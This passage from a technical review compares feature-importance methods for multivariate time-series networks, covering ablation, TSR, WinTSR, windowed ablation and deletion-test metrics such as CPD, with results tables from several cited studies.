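Single-window ablation can do worse than another method when a test deletes more than one window. The model $8 + 2c_2 + 10\max(c_1, c_3)$ also outputs 20 when every value is 1. Ablating one window at a time gives $c_2$ an error of 0.1 and the other two 0. Deleting the top two windows in that ranking removes $c_2$ but leaves either $c_1$ or $c_3$ in place, so the output only falls to 18. Shapley values rank $c_1$ and $c_3$ first, and deleting those two lowers the output to 10.

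The tester can reduce the advantage by using a different replacement value from the one used for the scores. The tester can also delete the top-ranked inputs from the training data as well and train a new network, a method called ROAR. Turbé and colleagues object that the new network may use different features from the old one, so the result describes the data more than the network under study. LOCO, which also retrains the network, differs from ablation in the same way.

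### The right time step but the wrong feature

Ismail and colleagues ran the first systematic benchmark of importance methods for multivariate time series in 2020. They generated 70 artificial datasets, with 50 features and 50 time steps per sample. In the informative cells, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained LSTMs, a variant of the LSTM that attends to earlier inputs, temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) and Transformers, and reported results for networks with accuracy above 95%. They compared ten methods, including ablation and occlusion.

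To avoid out-of-distribution inputs, they replaced deleted cells with new samples from the process that generated the background. They also set the amount to delete as a share of the total score rather than a number of cells, and weighted precision and recall by the scores.

Most combinations of network and method failed to find the informative cells. No method was clearly better than the others, and on the LSTM the deletion curves were hard to distinguish from those of a random ranking. A steep fall in accuracy did not indicate a correct ranking, because the methods with the steepest falls often had the lowest precision and recall.

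The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every feature at those steps. For temporal ablation, this is a worse mistake than missing the right time steps, because its final result is a score for each feature. It is hard to say how far this finding applies to ablation itself, because Ismail and colleagues published the separate results for ablation and occlusion only as graphs.

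Redundancy may explain part of the failure. In the datasets with large informative regions, more than 875 of the 2,500 cells (35%) carry the same signal. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 25 of those cells separates the classes almost perfectly. Deleting one of them should therefore barely affect a good classifier.

Turbé and colleagues also criticized the benchmark for using a constant shift as its signal, which lets a network classify a sample by its average without learning anything about order in time. They objected that the scoring assumes the network uses all the informative cells and nothing else. In their own artificial data, the class depends on the frequencies of waves in two features. They trained the networks with random amounts of noise so that noise would be a normal input during the deletion test. The six methods they tested did not include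 ablation or occlusion.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy called temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which works on top of any importance method:

1. Score every cell of the sample with the chosen method.
2. Set all the features at one time step to zero, score the cells again, and add up the absolute changes in the scores. This is the step's time relevance. Repeat for every step.
3. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, do the same for one feature at a time to get its feature relevance.
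4. Multiply the two numbers to get the cell's final score.

When applied to gradients on a TCN, TSR raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative region stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved between samples. TSR requires a lot of computation. If the threshold excludes half the time steps, a sample of 50 by 50 cells needs about 1,300 complete sets of scores.

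### WinTSR: rescaling with plain ablation

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, made this much cheaper by measuring changes in the network's output instead of changes in another method's scores. Both factors then come from ordinary ablation:

$$\text{score}(j,t) = \big|f(x) - f(x^{(j,t)})\big| \times \big|f(x) - f(x^{(\text{all},t)})\big|.$$

The first factor is the effect of ablating feature $j$ at time $t$. The second is the effect of ablating every feature at that time, and it is normalized. Scoring five features over 96 hours takes $480 + 96 = 576$ ablated runs plus the original run. The method ablates single time steps, despite the name "windowed".

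The second factor can hide important cells. If ablating one feature raises the output by 5 and ablating another at the same hour lowers it by 5, ablating both may leave the output unchanged, and both cells would then score zero.

Islam and Fox compared 11 methods on data about electricity use, road traffic and hospital deaths, deleting between 5% and 15% of the cells. The scores below are AOPCR values for electricity, where higher is better. The running times are averages in minutes.

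| Model | Type | Ablation | WinTSR | Integrated gradients | Time, ablation | Time, WinTSR | Time, TSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | Linear | 10.7 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 176 |
| MICN | Convolutional | 12.0 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 682 |
| SegRNN | Recurrent | 11.0 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 725 |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 10.7 | 12.7 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 1,002 |
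| CALF | Language model | 10.6 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 | Not run |

Integrated gradients had the highest score for three of the five models but did badly in the companion test, in which Islam and Fox kept only the top-ranked inputs and a smaller change in the forecast was better. The iTransformer's forecast changed by 24.8 with integrated gradients, 16.3 with ablation and 14.5 with WinTSR. WinTSR ranked first and ablation second on all three datasets when results were averaged over both tests and all five models.

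The top two methods are both forms of ablation, as one would expect from a deletion test. WinTSR's lead over plain ablation is hard to attribute to its handling of time, because it was ahead even on DLinear, a linear model in which time steps don't interact. Its lead there may come from the random replacement values, or from effects that cancel when the test deletes many cells together.

### Windows compared with single cells

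Ozyegen and colleagues removed single cells, as did Islam and Fox, so their results are limited evidence about longer windows. The most direct evidence on windows comes from Serramazza, Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), who used temporal ablation without calling it that in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*. They divided each feature into 5, 10, 15 or 20 windows of equal length, ablated one window at a time and averaged the results over the four settings.

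They used the artificial data of Turbé and colleagues with two irrelevant features added, making eight features of 500 steps each. The informative region is a block of 100 steps in two of the features. The table shows average precision for four classifiers, where a random ranking gets 0.052:

| Classifier | Ablation, single cells | Ablation, windows | Shapley sampling, windows | Time, single cells | Time, windows |
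| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvTran | 0.370 | 0.464 | 0.457 | 12 min | 14 s |
| MiniRocket | 0.186 | 0.465 | 0.477 | 42 min | 51 s |
| ResNet | 0.168 | 0.401 | 0.544 | 58 s | 1.2 s |
| dResNet | 0.154 | 0.523 | 0.584 | 1.9 h | 17 s |

Using windows improved ablation's precision for every classifier and made it at least 45 times faster. Shapley sampling with windows was more precise than ablation with windows for three of the four classifiers, but took 24 to 31 times as long. Windows that spanned all the features at once gave poor results, which supports ablating features separately.

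Part of the improvement arises because the informative cells form a solid block, which favors a method that gives neighboring cells the same score. The gain also depends on the metric. For ConvTran, the AUC for telling informative cells from the rest fell from 0.660 to 0.609.

Windows had a less clear advantage in deletion tests on two real datasets, of people jumping and lifting weights. Ablation scored higher with windows than with single cells in five of eight comparisons. Shapley sampling beat ablation for every classifier on the jumping data, even though the test removes inputs the same way ablation does. Interactions between inputs are a likely reason, since the test deletes many inputs together. But Shapley sampling took much longer. For ConvTran, Shapley sampling on single cells scored 0.777 in 5.3 minutes, while ablation with windows scored 0.677 in 0.63 seconds.

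### When the right window is unknown

Single-cell ablation may be impractical for long recordings. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied a network that predicts, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. Seven days of data with 231 features contain 465,696 cells, and each cell needs its own run. One-hour windows would reduce this to 38,808 runs and six-hour windows to 6,468. But Yadav and Subbian point out that nobody knows in advance how long the warning signs of circulatory failure last, so there is no obvious window length.

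Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods to data from two patients and compared the importance maps for two successive predictions, made five minutes apart during an episode of failure. A patient's condition should hardly change in that time, but the maps from ablation, occlusion and gradient methods differed considerably. The ablation maps looked like random noise. Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks such as Dynamask, whose maps changed smoothly over time.

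This evidence against ablation is weaker than it appears because the comparison is visual, covers only two patients and doesn't test whether any map is correct. Dynamask also penalizes sudden changes, which would make its maps smooth even if the network's behavior were not.

The study also reports that ablation and occlusion assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian had designed the network so that later readings could not affect earlier predictions. Ablating a later reading should therefore give a score of exactly zero, and nonzero scores suggest a problem in the network or the software. One possible cause is that the network processes several time steps together as a segment, which could let information leak backward within each segment. If so, the leak may also explain the noisy ablation maps.

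### Using the scores to choose features

Serramazza and colleagues also tested whether importance scores are useful in practice, using weightlifting data with 50 features, the horizontal and vertical positions of 25 body parts. They ablated ten windows per feature on ConvTran, then averaged the scores over time and samples. Apart from rescaling the scores before averaging, this is how temporal ablation calculates importance scores. Ablation and Shapley sampling selected the same eight features, and ablation took about a minute.

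They then trained new classifiers on different sets of features. These are the best accuracies from five training runs:

| Features | dResNet | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | Rocket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 chosen by importance score | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| 8 chosen by experts | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
| All 50 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.823 |

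The selection greatly helped dResNet and ResNet but made little difference to ConvTran, the network that the scores described. The two sets of eight features share only three, the vertical positions of both elbows and the right wrist, yet they work about equally well, so many body parts evidently carry similar information. Other sets of eight might therefore work too, but the study did not include a random selection for comparison. Because the classifiers were new, the experiment measures how useful the features are for training, not how much the original ConvTran relied on them.

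### Effects that cancel in a deletion test

*TIMING* argues against deleting all the top-ranked inputs at once, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose deleting one input raises the output by 5, deleting another lowers it by 5, and deleting either of two weaker inputs raises it by 1. After two deletions, a method that correctly ranks the strong pair first gets a change of 0, so it scores lower than a method that ranks the weak pair first and gets a change of 2.

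They showed that this metric is easy to exploit. In a network that predicts death in hospital, deleting the top 10% of inputs by the absolute size of their integrated gradients left 97.4% of the predictions unchanged. Ranking by the signed values, so that the deleted inputs all pushed in the same direction, lowered this to 85.5%. The signed ranking looked far better by that metric, although it left out strong inputs that pushed the other way.

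A second objection is that tests that measure accuracy can give a lower score to a method that correctly identifies which inputs a network relies on. If one of those inputs is misleading, deleting it can make the network's predictions more accurate, which the test counts against the method.

The proposed alternative deletes inputs one at a time and adds up the changes along the way. The cumulative prediction difference is

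$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\big\|_1,$$

where $F$ gives the probabilities of all the classes and $x_k$ is the sample without its $k$ highest-ranked inputs. In the example above, the strong pair now scores 10 and the weak pair 2. A companion metric, cumulative prediction preservation, starts from the lowest-ranked inputs and should be small.

CPD solves the cancellation problem but is still biased toward ablation. In an additive model, CPD equals the sum of the deleted inputs' separate effects, so ranking inputs by ablating them one at a time gives the highest possible score. This makes occlusion's low score on the hospital data surprising. Its CPD after 50 deletions was 0.016, compared with 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.366 for the paper's own method. On an artificial dataset, the three methods had similar scores of 0.191, 0.196 and 0.208, respectively.

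Missing readings may explain the difference. The paper describes occlusion as replacing values with zeros or random numbers. If the hospital data store missing readings as zeros, replacing one with a random number makes it look like a real measurement, and the network's output may change a lot. The cell then gets a high score, but the test replaces its zero with another zero, so the output stays the same. Integrated gradients that start from zero always give such a cell a score of zero.

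### Why the rankings disagree

*TIMING* used the same intensive-care database as Islam and Fox to predict the same outcome, but their rankings differed. In *TIMING*, integrated gradients came second of 14 methods by CPD and occlusion came third from last. Islam and Fox ranked ablation second of 11 methods and integrated gradients eighth. Both studies scored single cells, but they explained different networks. Islam and Fox also drew replacement values at random and measured the fall in AUC, while the hospital test in *TIMING* used zeros and added up changes in probability.

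Changing the definition of a correct answer can also reverse a ranking. On the switch-feature data of Tonekaboni and colleagues, FIT did far better than occlusion. On data of the same name in *TIMING*, occlusion had a precision of 0.902 and FIT 0.522. The metrics are not identical, but the reversal is probably due mainly to different definitions of a correct answer. Many later studies count the active feature as important at every time step, whereas Tonekaboni and colleagues do not.

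The choice of replacement values also affects the results. When Serramazza and colleagues ran the deletion test for ConvTran on the weightlifting data, three replacements each ranked a different method first. On their artificial data, replacing values with standard random noise eventually made all four classifiers predict the same class for every sample, so the methods got nearly equal scores. They therefore averaged over up to six replacements and discarded those for which a method did not beat a random ranking by at least 15%.

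There is no standard set of replacements to average over. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) tests 23 replacements, including values 100 times as large as the largest in the sample. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) uses four and also averages over a committee of other classifiers. The committee makes the result depend less on the quirks of one model, but the result then measures whether an input matters to accurate classifiers in general, which may differ from whether it matters to the network under study.

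The two kinds of test can disagree even on the same network and data. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) created eight datasets in which the two classes contain the same pattern at different strengths or lengths. They scored gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion in two ways. One score measured how closely the importance map matched the known location of the pattern. The other was the difference between the results of deleting the least important time steps first and deleting the most important first.

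The known-answer score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The deletion score was higher for the other class in six. Occlusion shows the reversal clearly on a ResNet that distinguishes weak sine waves from strong ones:

| Test | Weak waves | Strong waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known answer | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Deletion, replaced with zeros | 0.561 | 0.231 |

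The average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across all datasets and classes, so a good deletion score was little evidence that a method had found the pattern.

The known answer may be too strict. When the pattern was a constant shift in level, the methods seemed to highlight its edges. A network can detect a shift from the edges alone, so those maps may describe the network accurately even though they miss most of the marked region. These series have only one feature each, so the experiment tests whether a method finds the right moment, not whether it ranks features correctly.
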